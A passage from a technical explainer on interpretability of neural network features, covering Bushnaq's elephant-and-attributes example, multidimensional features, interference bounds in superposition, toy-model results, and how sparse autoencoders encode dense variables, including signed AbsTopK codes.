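| Both, with halved coefficients | 51 | 1,001 |

These counts leave out the weak interference between animals, which a threshold can remove. The fifty edges from the attributes to the elephant circuit are also weak, but they must be counted because together they supply the entire readout of 1 when an elephant is present, each contributing 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.02. With halved coefficients, the elephant node supplies 0.5 and the fifty attributes supply the other 0.5, so a circuit that reads only one feature still appears to depend on dozens.

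A graph for a single input can hide the problem. With the animal dictionary and a text about an elephant, only one of the 1,000 edges into the size circuit is active, because only one animal feature is active. The graph shows a link from "elephant" to a circuit about, for example, what fits through a door. For a text about a mouse, the graph shows a link from "mouse" instead. A reader has to compare many such graphs to see that the circuit responds to size.

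### Is an elephant without a label a feature?

Several readers of Bushnaq's example objected that it has no true elephant feature. If the animal directions are sums of attributes, they argued, the attributes are the basic units and an animal is just a combination that often occurs. Two species with the same fifty attribute values would have the same activation vector, so the vector could not distinguish them. A true elephant feature would need its own direction, which stays the same whether the elephant is small, furry or pink. The objectors compared the animal directions to a "red triangle" latent that an SAE learns from data in which colour and shape vary independently, a latent most people would call a mistake.

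Bushnaq accepts that the vector cannot represent an elephant apart from its attributes, but denies that this determines what the features are. Every activation vector can also be described completely in terms of neurons, yet that description explains little about what the network computes. Similarly, a graph with only the attributes as nodes would obscure every circuit that stores facts about a particular animal.

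The objectors also doubted that the scheme could represent a tiny elephant. Bushnaq gives two ways to do it. The network can subtract $u_{\text{size}}$, which adds "tiny" at full strength. If the elephant's own size value is 0.14, the size readout becomes 0.14 − 1 = −0.86 and the elephant readout falls from 1 to 0.86, so circuits that read "elephant" still respond. The network can instead give tiny elephants their own point in the subspace, as if they were another species. If this point differs from the elephant's only in having a size value of −0.14, its elephant readout is 0.96, and most circuits for elephants would also respond to tiny elephants, and vice versa.

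But reversing the values of $k$ attributes lowers the elephant readout to $1 - 2k/50$. After twelve reversals the readout is 0.52, just above the threshold in the example, and after thirteen it is 0.48, just below. The network can compensate by exaggerating some of the elephant's other attributes, since an elephant readout of 1 is only one linear condition on fifty numbers. However, the fifty values together completely determine the readout.

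Bushnaq replies that random directions would not allow arbitrary combinations either. In 50 dimensions, about seven features with interference of 0.14 each can add up to a false readout of 1 if their contributions have the same sign. By this argument, the two schemes have similar capacity limits, but the objection about identity remains, because a scheme with labels gives an elephant and a rabbit different vectors even when they have the same attributes.

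For that reason Bushnaq also offers a version with labels. The animals now occupy 100 dimensions, 50 for attributes and 50 in which each animal has a random direction. With $\ell_i$ for the animal's label and $m_i$ for its combination of attributes, each of length 1,

$$d_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(\ell_i + m_i)$$

A circuit that reads "size" still has an edge from every animal direction. But a new dictionary, with 1,000 labels and 50 attributes, can now rebuild the vector without counting anything twice. Dictionary learning works here if the animal circuits read only the labels, because the new dictionary then has the right coefficients for every circuit. It fails if they read the whole of $d_i$, because the feature they use is then spread over one label and 50 attributes.

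Circuits have a reason to read the whole direction $d_i$, because it separates animals better than the label alone does, as long as the animals have their usual attributes. The readout along $d_i$ is 1 for the right animal and typically has a size of 0.1 for an animal with random label and attributes. Along the label alone, the corresponding numbers are 0.71 and 0.1. An objector had argued that if pink elephants never come up in training, nothing stops a circuit for elephants from reading "elephant plus grey". If atypical animals are common in the training data, the label is safer to read.

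Fine-tuning, in which a trained network learns from additional data, raises a further objection. Suppose the network learns how many points each animal's name is worth in Scrabble and stores this as a 51st attribute. An old circuit, such as one that stores the fact that elephants fear mice, would still read the original fifty attributes, while new circuits would read all fifty-one. The network would then have two different representations of an elephant, and any tool that named the first "elephant" would misdescribe the second. If the network had a separate label for elephants, old and new circuits could share it.

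The two elephant directions can be very close, with a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{50/51}$, or about 0.99, if the new attribute has the same weight as the old ones. Bushnaq agrees that a good tool should show two related but distinct features here, but replies that ordinary networks have the same problem. Fine-tuning can move an elephant direction slightly to reduce interference with new features, while an old circuit still reads the old direction. The objector distinguishes this random shift from a meaningful one. Bushnaq does not think the distinction matters for a tool precise enough to detect the shift.

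Part of the remaining dispute is over the word "feature". If a feature has to vary independently of all others, the elephant in the first version is not one. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which Bushnaq co-wrote, instead proposes to define features as properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms, its term for the separate steps of a network's algorithm. By this definition, an elephant is a feature if the network has mechanisms specifically for elephants, with or without a label. The paper similarly argues that an SAE latent for Einstein has a direction resembling those of physics-related latents because the network applies its physics mechanisms along that direction. This is a hypothesis that the paper does not test on that network.

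### When a set of directions is one feature

Another option is to treat the whole 50-dimensional subspace as one feature. Chris Olah discusses such multidimensional features in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He and others had earlier defined linear representations in a way that required every feature to correspond to one direction. Olah now thinks that definition conflated two claims, one about how many dimensions a feature has and one about how features combine, and that the second matters more.

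The revised definition has two conditions. The first is composition as addition, meaning that the network represents features that are present together by the sum of their vectors. The second is intensity as scaling, meaning that the network represents a more intense feature by a longer vector in the same direction. Neither condition limits a feature to one dimension. Olah considers a third condition, that a linear function should recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but leaves open whether it belongs in the definition.

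In this account, a multidimensional feature is a continuous set of points, such as a curve or a surface. Scaling a point moves it along a ray from zero. Each ray has a fixed meaning, so moving along it changes only the intensity, and changing the meaning requires changing the angle. The feature resembles an infinite collection of one-dimensional features, one for each ray, none of which is special.

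Olah suggests two ways to decide between one multidimensional feature and several one-dimensional features that occur together. The first is to check for continuity. For example, if the network represents midnight on Tuesday by a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days of the week look more like a single feature. The second is to check whether some set of one-dimensional features is a particularly natural way to describe the points.

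The animals are not clearly a single feature or a set of separate ones. A point between a wolf and a dog might well represent an animal between the two, which favours a single feature. But if features compose by addition, the sum of the wolf and dog directions means that both animals are present. The example also has two natural sets of directions, the 1,000 that the animal circuits read and the 50 that the attribute circuits read. Calling the subspace one feature avoids counting the same vector twice, but it leaves out which directions the circuits use.

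A multidimensional feature can safely be combined with others by addition if it is nearly orthogonal to all of them. Olah notes that this condition is sufficient and that the exact requirement is more complicated. But an animal feature that contains the size direction cannot be orthogonal to a house feature that uses the same direction. The case for treating a subspace as a single feature is therefore strongest when no other features use it and no directions within it have special circuits.

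*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) uses a description between the two. It divides activation space into regions and writes an activation vector as the centre of its region plus a local variation. If elephants had a region of their own, a small elephant would be the elephant centre plus a change in size. This description is compact and counts nothing twice, but its coefficients differ from what an attribute circuit reads. If the size value is 0.14 at the centre and −0.14 for the small elephant, the local change is −0.28, while the size circuit reads −0.14.

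### Do real models read both kinds of direction?

Bushnaq expects such cases to be common, because a language model consists of many circuits and there is little reason for them all to use the same set of directions. This is a conjecture about trained networks, and activation statistics alone cannot confirm it. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which help to explain their statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model's computations use. When a reader pointed out that an analyst could detect compositional structure without examining later layers, the author replied that the presence of this structure in the activations does not show that the model uses it.

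The direction along which a network stores a feature also doesn't determine the direction along which a circuit reads it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the two can be almost orthogonal, but that they must be closely aligned if both vectors have lengths near 1. Suppose a circuit reads a feature at full strength, so that the dot product of the storage vector $d$ and the reading vector $p$ is 1. Their cosine similarity is then $1/(\lVert p \rVert \lVert d \rVert)$, which is only 0.1 if $d$ has length 1 and $p$ has length 10. To find out which features a circuit uses, researchers therefore have to examine the circuit as well as the stored directions.

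A direct test would look for both kinds of circuit in one subspace and then change one readout while holding the other fixed. In the animal example, adding $u_{\text{size}} - 0.14\,d_{\text{elephant}}$ to the activation vector raises the size readout by 0.98 and leaves the elephant readout unchanged. If the network uses both families, its judgements of size should change and its recall of facts about elephants should not. No experiment found so far, from 2025 or 2026, has run this full test, but several come close to parts of it.

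One of them concerns attributes. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, examined 360 words in two Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters. For each of 32 scales, such as soft to hard or ugly to beautiful, they averaged the differences between the activation vectors of ten pairs of opposites and used the result as the scale's direction. The words' readouts along these directions correlated with human ratings on every scale, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8.

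They then added one of the directions to the activation vectors at the word's tokens and asked the model to rate the word on the other scales. The ratings shifted more on scales whose directions had a higher cosine similarity to the added one. This is causal evidence that later parts of the model depend on attribute directions. The experiment did not test whether other circuits identify the word from the same subspace.

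It also shows that the example is too simple, because real attributes overlap. The first three principal components, the directions that account for the most variance, covered more than 45% of the variance among the 32 directions in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. If the 32 directions were orthogonal, any three components would cover 9.4%. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) suggests that such overlap arises because attributes are correlated in language and thought, not as an accident of superposition. Heavily overlapping attributes are less able to distinguish words, so representing word identity probably requires further dimensions. That would favour Bushnaq's second version, in which animals have labels.

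Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed case of two descriptions for one subspace in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last break. Using a relative of the SAE that works on several layers at once, they found ten features for this count. Each responds to a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and usually two are active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues also call these ten features a family, meaning that together they cover the values of one variable.

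The average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a curve, and 95% of their variance lies in six dimensions. The same variable can therefore be described by ten features, most of them inactive on any given token, or by six coordinates that are generally all non-zero. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses this subspace by replacing the activation vector's component in it with the average for a different count. This changed where the model broke the line.

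At least one circuit uses the subspace as a whole. In the residual stream, the directions for the current character count form one curve and those for the line width form another, with cosine similarities between the two sets of at most about 0.25. The circuit includes an attention head, a part of a transformer that compares the current token with earlier ones and copies information from those that match. The head's weights rotate the two curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. As a result, the head attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. The rotation is a single linear operation on the curves, but describing it with sparse features requires a collection of separate interactions between count features and width features.

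It is less clear whether another circuit reads just one of the ten ranges. An encoder could detect a range even if no circuit in the network did. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues find that a linear function of the residual stream after layer 1 accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the character count, but they conclude that the model does not represent the count along a single line.

Bushnaq proposes starting from the circuits, by splitting the network's weights into simple parts and checking which directions each part reads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) does this for a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Each part of a weight matrix reads along one direction and writes along another, so the method could in principle find a part that reads "elephant" and a part that reads "size" in the same layer. The paper's detailed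 examples cover other behaviours, including pronouns, closing brackets and emoticons. Two of the parts that help to predict a closing angle bracket belong to the same weight matrix, and one of them responds to a wider range of closing marks. This shows that parts reading the same activation vector can differ in how general they are, but it does not establish that they belong to two families that each span the same subspace.

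## Why can sparse features share dimensions when dense ones cannot?

In the animal example, a 50-dimensional space held 1,000 sparse features but only 50 dense attributes. The difference comes from interference, which grows with the number of features active at once.

### How interference grows with density

Suppose a network stores $n$ features along random unit vectors $w_1, \dots, w_n$ in $d$ dimensions. The features are independent, and each is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. As before, the readout $r_j$ of feature $j$ is its value $f_j$ plus the interference $\sum_{i \neq j} f_i\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$.

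The dot product of two random directions is zero on average. Its variance is $1/d$, because the squared projections of a vector of length 1 onto $d$ orthogonal axes add up to 1 and no axis is special. Each interfering feature is active with probability $p$, so its term has variance $p/d$. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to

$$\text{Var}(r_j - f_j) \approx \frac{np}{d}$$

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this gives:

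| Probability $p$ | Active features on average | Variance of the error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 3,000 | 3 | 1.7 |

The signal is 0 when a feature is absent and 1 when it is present. If each feature is active with probability $p = 0.001$, a threshold of 0.5 is five standard deviations of the error away from both values, so it almost always identifies correctly whether the feature is present. At $p = 0.3$, the error is typically larger than the signal of a present feature.

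Part of that error is the same for every token, and a bias can subtract it. The remaining variance is $np(1-p)/d$, or 2.1 at $p = 0.3$, so the typical error is still 1.4. Thresholding at 0.5 would then misclassify the feature on more than a third of tokens, whereas always guessing "absent" would be wrong on only 30%. The factor $1-p$ also means that features active on 99.9% of tokens, which become sparse when their zero point is shifted, interfere as little as features active on 0.1%.

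If all active features have the same value, the error depends only on the dimension and $np$, the average number of active features (the mean L0). In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the error would be about 0.17 at a mean L0 of 70 and 0.29 at a mean L0 of 200.

Choosing the directions more carefully hardly helps. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), a survey of the theory, gives a lower bound on the total squared overlap of $n$ directions. In the example, a feature's squared cosine similarities with all the others must add up to at least 9 on average, and with random directions they add up to 10.

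### Why the readout has to be non-linear

Sparsity alone does not make a linear readout accurate by the usual measure, mean squared error relative to the feature's variance. The feature has variance $p(1-p)$ and the interference has variance $np(1-p)/d$, so the ratio of interference variance to feature variance is $n/d$ for any $p$. In the example, the interference has ten times the variance of the feature even at $p = 0.001$.

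The readout can use a different direction from the one that stores the feature, but this only helps to a point. For independent features of equal variance, Shi and colleagues show that any set of linear readouts leaves an average share of at least $1 - d/n$ of the variance unexplained. That is 90% in the example. If the readouts may leave at most a share $\varepsilon$ unexplained, then

$$n \leq \frac{d}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

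With a tolerance of 10%, 1,000 dimensions hold at most 1,111 features. If the features are Gaussian, a typical dense case, the limit also applies to non-linear readouts, because the best estimate of a Gaussian variable from weighted sums of Gaussian variables is linear. Independent dense features therefore need about one dimension each. Storing them in orthogonal directions is the simplest way to do this, though *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* points out that the stored directions can overlap if each readout direction is orthogonal to all the other features' stored directions.

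Sparse features escape the limit because a non-linear readout can discard interference while they are inactive. In the smallest example that Shi and colleagues work through, two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. The activation is $x = f_1 - f_2$, and the readouts are $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$. Both are exact unless the two features are active together, in which case they cancel and both readouts are 0. Each readout explains a share of

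$$1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

of its feature's variance. This is 99.9% at $p = 0.001$, 57% at $p = 0.3$ and nothing at $p = 0.5$. The best linear readout explains 50% at every $p$.

No readout, however complex, can recover information that is lost when features are added together. For example, if three features point 120° apart in a plane, ReLU readouts can exactly recover any one that is active alone. But if all three are active with equal values, they sum to zero, just as if none were active. Sparse features seldom cause this problem because they are seldom active together.

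Networks could in principle pack dense values more tightly by storing them non-linearly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe a scheme that stores two values in different digits of one number. For example, 0.37 and 0.62 can be stored as 0.362, where the 3 approximates the first value and the 62 gives the second. Recovering the two values requires very steep functions, and Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks use such schemes widely.

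### The compressed-sensing bound

A threshold on one readout is a crude method. Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse vectors from few measurements, asks how many dimensions are enough for the best methods. If at most $k$ of $n$ features are active, the answer is

$$d \geq C\,k \log\frac{n}{k}$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the accuracy required. Up to this constant, the number is both necessary for reliable recovery and sufficient with suitable directions, such as random ones. The recovery method is again to minimise the sum of absolute coefficients.

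With 10,000 features, the right-hand side is $69\,C$ for 10 active features and $3{,}612\,C$ for 3,000. Recovering 3,000 active features from 1,000 dimensions is impossible whatever the value of $C$, because even someone who knew which features were active would have only 1,000 equations for 3,000 unknown values.

For a fixed number of active features, the bound lets the total number of features grow exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is misleading if each feature has a fixed probability of being active, because $k$ then grows with $n$. Substituting $k = np$ gives

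$$n \leq \frac{d}{C\,p \log(1/p)}$$

so the number of features is only proportional to the dimension. The factor of proportionality depends strongly on sparsity, and it is about 52 times larger at $p = 0.001$ than at $p = 0.3$.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) applies the bound to the widths of real models, leaving out the constant. The same calculation for the earlier SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, gives 382 dimensions at an L0 of 70 and 881 at an L0 of 200. Both are well below the model's 2,304 dimensions, whereas the coherence bound covered only 26 active latents. But Klindt and colleagues stress that an SAE's simple encoder cannot achieve optimal recovery.

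A network that reads its own features linearly needs more dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that the number required grows almost like $k^2$, and that about $k^2 \log n$ is enough. The square comes from requiring a small error for every possible combination of active features. If every overlap is at most $\mu$, the interference can reach $k\mu$ when all the contributions have the same sign, so $\mu$ must be about $\varepsilon/k$ to keep the error within $\varepsilon$. Random directions have overlaps that small only if $d$ is about $k^2 \log n / \varepsilon^2$ or larger. On a typical token the contributions partly cancel, and the error grows only like $\sqrt{k}$, as in the first calculation.

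### What trained toy models do

These bounds show which arrangements are possible, but training might not find them. Elhage and colleagues tested this in 2022 with small networks whose features they had chosen themselves. Each feature was zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list of values $f$ into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

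$$x = Wf, \qquad \hat{f} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top x + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the features' directions, and a column of length near zero means that the network has dropped the feature. Training minimised a squared error in which each feature had its own importance $I_i$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat{f}_i)^2$$

One experiment had 20 features, five dimensions and importances of $0.7^i$, so each feature mattered 30% less than the one before. When all features were always active, the network gave the five most important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them along shared directions. The less important features shared first, and the most important ones did so at higher sparsity. Sharing began with pairs pointing in opposite directions and later took other forms. A network without the ReLU kept only the five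 most important features at every level of sparsity, consistent with the limit on linear readouts.

Splitting the loss by the number of active features shows why sparse features can share dimensions. At low $p$, tokens with a single active feature contribute far more to the loss than tokens with several. On single-feature tokens, negative interference adds no loss because the ReLU turns it into zero. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference.

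Importance determines which features the network drops when sharing is too costly. Elhage and colleagues studied this with two features in one dimension, varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The network either gave one feature the whole dimension or stored both in opposite directions, and the change between these solutions was sharp. The binary example explains why. If the more important feature has importance 1 and the other has importance $I$, dropping the latter costs $Ip$, while sharing costs $(1+I)p^2$. Sharing is better if

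$$p < \frac{I}{1+I}$$

The threshold is 50% for equally important features and 9% if one matters a tenth as much as the other. It would be lower if the network predicted the dropped feature's average value instead of zero. For equally important features, it would be 33%.

Dense features can also share a dimension, but the network then can't tell them apart. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a model without a bias. He found that when both features are dense and important, the best solution can give them the same direction, so the network stores roughly their sum.

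With many equally important features, Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each one had to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{w}_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{w}_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature orthogonal to all others has $D_i = 1$, and each feature in an antipodal pair has $D_i = 1/2$. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at fractions that correspond to regular shapes, such as $2/3$ for triangles and $2/5$ for pentagons. The researchers suspected that these shapes were partly peculiar to the toy model. In any model, however, the values of $D_i$ cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions.

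How dense is too dense to share depends on more than frequency. Shi and colleagues review a result by Scherlis and colleagues (2022) for a related model with a quadratic loss and independent features. It concerns the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. Sharing can be optimal if the kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a Gaussian variable. Below 3, each feature gets a full dimension or none. For a binary feature the kurtosis is

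$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 3$$

which is 998 at $p = 0.001$ and 1.8 at $p = 0.3$. It falls below 3 when $p$ is between 21% and 79%. In this model, then, a binary feature that is active on 15% of tokens can still share dimensions, although it counts as dense by the usual 10% threshold.

### Correlated and mutually exclusive features

All of these limits assume independent features. If features are correlated, the smallest possible total error of linear readouts is

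$$\sum_{k > d} \lambda_k$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$-th principal component of the feature values. For independent features with equal variance $\sigma^2$, this is $(n-d)\,\sigma^2$, the limit from before. But if 1,000 dense features are all weighted sums of the same 50 variables, only 50 of the $\lambda_k$ are above zero, and 50 dimensions hold all 1,000 features without error. The limit for dense features therefore applies to the number of independent ways in which they vary.

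Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that networks take advantage of this. They trained the toy model on passages from Wikipedia, with one binary feature for each of the 10,000 most frequent words after removing words such as prepositions. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the names of the months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months often occur together. No two of these directions were orthogonal, yet a linear readout explained 98% of the variance.

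Interference between correlated features can even help. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, the readout explained more than half of the variance in real passages but almost none when the word occurred alone, because most of the signal came from related words. Where these words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal. However, such a readout depends on the correlations in the training data, so it fails on a word in an unusual context.

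Prieto and colleagues also found that this strategy was more common in networks with few dimensions or with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The squared weights sum to $n$ when each of $n$ features has a direction of length 1, but only to $d$ when the network projects onto the $d$ main components.

Whether two features can share dimensions depends on how often they are active together. Features that occur together but vary independently are harder to store. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on sets of features that were always active at the same time but had unrelated values. Where possible, the networks made the features within a set nearly orthogonal and let different sets overlap. With fewer dimensions available, they placed the features in a set side by side, and with fewer still, they kept only the sum of those features. The family of 50 jointly active features in the earlier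 table is such a set. Each feature is active on only 2% of tokens, but the family needs about 50 dimensions of its own whenever it is active. Other families can use the same dimensions on other tokens.

Mutually exclusive features are at the other extreme. If exactly one of 50 language features is active on each token, the readout of an inactive one receives interference only from the active one. With random directions, this interference is typically of size $1/\sqrt{d}$, however many languages there are. Some language feature is always active, yet all 50 can fit into far fewer than 50 dimensions. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) examined a toy model with two groups of features, where only features from different groups can be active together. The network represented the two groups in orthogonal subspaces, and features within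 each group overlapped.

### A few dense features beside many sparse ones

A network with both kinds of feature can still use superposition. Suppose 20 independent features, each active on 30% of tokens, are added to the 10,000 features with $p = 0.001$ in 1,000 dimensions. If the added features also have the value 1 and random directions, the typical error of the sparse readouts rises only from 0.10 to 0.12. If their values are ten times as large, the error rises to 0.66, even with a bias to remove the constant part of their interference.

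Giving each dense feature its own dimension removes all interference with it. The sparse features then share 980 dimensions instead of 1,000, but their typical error stays at 0.10.

Training may favour this separation because it reduces interference. If two features overlap with cosine similarity $c$, each disturbs the other's linear readout whenever it is active, so with values of 1 the average squared error is $c^2(p_i + p_j)$. When one feature is dense and the other is rare, the dense feature's frequency accounts for most of this error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also states that a frequent feature incurs a larger penalty than a rare one for the same overlap.

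Elhage and colleagues observed the effect on a small scale. Five features, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions. When one feature became more frequent, the others moved away from it, and when it became rarer, they moved closer to it. Once it was rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four in two antipodal pairs.

A ReLU reduces the interference between a dense and a rare feature that share a dimension, but the rare feature loses a much larger share of its variance. Suppose an antipodal pair has frequencies of 30% and 0.1%. The two features are active together on only 0.03% of tokens, so the readout of the dense feature explains 99.9% of its variance. The rare feature disappears on 30% of the tokens where it occurs, so its readout explains only 70% of its variance.

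Prieto and colleagues' word experiment shows a similar division among features of very different frequencies. In a network with 800 dimensions, linear readouts were adequate for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words, about five times the number of dimensions, needed a non-linear readout. This network only had to rebuild lists of words, so the result does not show that language models divide their space the same way, although researchers have reported dense subspaces in them.

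## What does an SAE do with a single dense variable?

If a language model has a dense subspace, an SAE has to reconstruct it too, even though its sparsity mechanism discourages frequently active latents. The simplest case is a single dense variable along one direction.

### A variable spread over a range

Suppose a variable $v$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the network stores it along the direction $d$, so that $x = v\,d$. The coefficients of an ordinary SAE cannot be negative, so a latent with direction $d$ can only add a nonnegative multiple of $d$ to the constant $b$. To reconstruct every value with this one latent, the SAE must set $b$ to the minimum, $-d$. The coefficient is then $v + 1$, which is positive on almost every token and averages 1.

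With two latents, $b$ can stay in the middle, at zero. The latent along $d$ has the coefficient $\max(v, 0)$, and the latent along $-d$ has $\max(-v, 0)$. Each is active on half the tokens, and they are never active together. Their coefficients add up to $|v|$, which averages 0.5. This antipodal pair therefore has half the L1 penalty of the single latent for the same reconstruction.

A single latent can have a lower loss if it leaves some reconstruction error, but the loss is still higher than the pair's. With $\lambda = 0.02$ in the L1 loss given earlier, the best single latent has its zero point at −0.81 and is inactive for the lowest tenth of the values. This lowers the total loss from 0.020 to 0.017, compared with 0.010 for the pair.

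### A feature that is usually on

For an on-off feature, shifting the zero point as described earlier gives a lower average coefficient. Suppose a feature has the value 1 on 80% of tokens and 0 on the other 20%. If $b$ is at "off", one latent has an average coefficient of 0.8. If $b$ is at "on", one latent along $-d$ fires only on the 20% of tokens where the feature is off, so the average coefficient is 0.2 and a second latent would have nothing to encode.

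The L1 penalty therefore favours an SAE that has a latent for the feature's absence and none for the feature itself. If the feature marked English text in a mostly English data set, a researcher would find a latent for "not English". For an on-off feature with frequency $p$, the penalty is proportional to $p$ when $b$ is set to the "off" value and to $1 - p$ when $b$ is set to the "on" value, so "on" is the better choice when $p$ is above 50%.

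### Why two latents are enough

Both examples follow from a result in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026). The theory uses the L1 loss given earlier, with $2\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$. It has no encoder, and the coefficients take whatever non-negative values minimise the loss, as they would if the SAE had a perfect encoder.

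If all the data lies on one line, an optimal dictionary needs at most two latents. Every useful latent points one way or the other along the line, and moving activity between two latents that point the same way changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, so one latent for each direction is enough. Adding a latent for a small cluster of extreme values, which Dorrell had considered, would improve neither. In a simulation with ten latents, the trained SAE used only two, and their coefficients matched the predicted ones. Solutions that divide the same activity among more latents are equally good, and it is not known why training did not produce them.

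If the penalty is small, the best position for $b$ is the median of the data. Reconstruction is then almost exact, so the penalty is proportional to the average distance between the data and $b$. If more tokens lie above $b$ than below it, moving $b$ up slightly shortens more distances than it lengthens. The average distance is therefore smallest when equal numbers of tokens lie above and below $b$.

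If more than half of the data sits at an extreme value, the median is that value. All other data then lies on one side of $b$, and one latent suffices. Dorrell confirms this threshold by asking when a second latent would lower the loss. Suppose a share $q$ of the tokens has the minimum value and the rest lie well above it. With one latent, the best $b$ is above the minimum by

$$\lambda\,\frac{1 - q}{q}$$

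which is also the error on the tokens at the minimum. A second latent helps only if some error exceeds $\lambda$, and here that happens when $q$ is below one half.

Near the threshold, adding a second latent reduces total average activity very little. For example, a feature might be 0 on 40% of tokens and spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the rest. Its median is then 1/6, and the optimal pair of latents has a total average activity of 0.283, compared with 0.3 for a single latent that starts from 0. One latent of this pair fires mainly on tokens where the feature is absent.

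At most half of the data can lie on either side of the median, so neither latent of an optimal pair is active on more than 50% of tokens. A larger penalty shifts $b$ slightly and leaves values within $\lambda$ of $b$ without any active latent, but the condition for the best $b$ still limits each latent to at most half of the tokens. Dorrell points out that this limit matches the range of 10% to 50% that Sun and colleagues give for dense latents. However, Sun and colleagues also refer to earlier reports of latents active on more than 50% of tokens, so real SAEs do not always stay within this limit.

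### From a line to rays

In more than one dimension, the optimal solution depends on the number of latents. If two latents with orthogonal directions reconstruct an activation vector with coefficients 3 and 4, their L1 penalty is 7. A single latent pointing from $b$ to the activation vector could reconstruct it with a coefficient of 5. With enough latents, the optimum therefore has at most one active latent per token, and tokens share a latent if their activation vectors lie on the same ray from $b$.

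For a small penalty, the best $b$ is the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data. In Dorrell's two-dimensional test with cross-shaped data and a dictionary of 30 latents, $b$ settled in the middle of the cross and only four latents were ever active, one for each arm. The antipodal pair is the same arrangement with two arms instead of four.

The 50% limit also applies to rays, so at most half the data can lie in any one direction from $b$. At the geometric median, the unit vectors from $b$ to the data points sum to zero, unless some of the data lies exactly at $b$, and they could not cancel if more than half pointed the same way. But data spread over a plane lies on infinitely many rays, so for such data the theory predicts ever finer splitting as the dictionary grows.

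### How far the theory applies to real SAEs

Leaving out the encoder makes no difference for data on a line, because a linear map followed by a ReLU can produce the optimal coefficients exactly, but in general an ordinary encoder falls short of the optimum. The 50% threshold for using a single latent applies to small penalties. A real SAE never receives one variable alone, because the readout along any direction includes interference from many other features.

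The explanation based on the L1 penalty is also incomplete, because antipodal pairs appear in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs too, which don't penalize the size of coefficients. For the evenly spread variable, a penalty on the number of active latents doesn't favor a pair, because one latent is active on each token in either solution. A JumpReLU SAE can lower this penalty by leaving values close to $b$ unencoded, but the reduction is the same whether $b$ is in the middle of the range or near the end.

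This tie disappears if the variable has a bell-shaped distribution, because more values lie near the mean. If values within 0.3 standard deviations of $b$ are not worth encoding, a pair centred on the mean is inactive on 24% of tokens, while a single latent with $b$ two standard deviations below the mean is inactive on less than 5%. A similar argument applies to TopK, where a pair that is inactive on a token leaves room for another latent. Training can therefore favour pairs in these SAEs too, but this depends on the shape of the distribution.

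### Signed codes

The pair is only necessary because coefficients cannot be negative. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, remove this restriction. They show that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders each correspond to one step of a standard sparse-coding algorithm with a ban on negative coefficients. Without the ban, TopK becomes AbsTopK, also known as AbsoluteTopK, which keeps the $k$ pre-activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs:

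$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } |z_i| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An AbsTopK SAE allows negative coefficients, so it can encode the evenly spread variable with one latent whose coefficient is $v$. The coefficient's average absolute value is 0.5, the same as the total for the pair, but the dictionary needs only one direction. The 50% limit no longer applies, so this latent can be active on nearly every token. The same variable can therefore give latents with different frequencies, depending on whether the code allows negative values.

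Zhu and colleagues give the example of a latent that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. They trained SAEs on four language models, and AbsTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU for most levels of sparsity.

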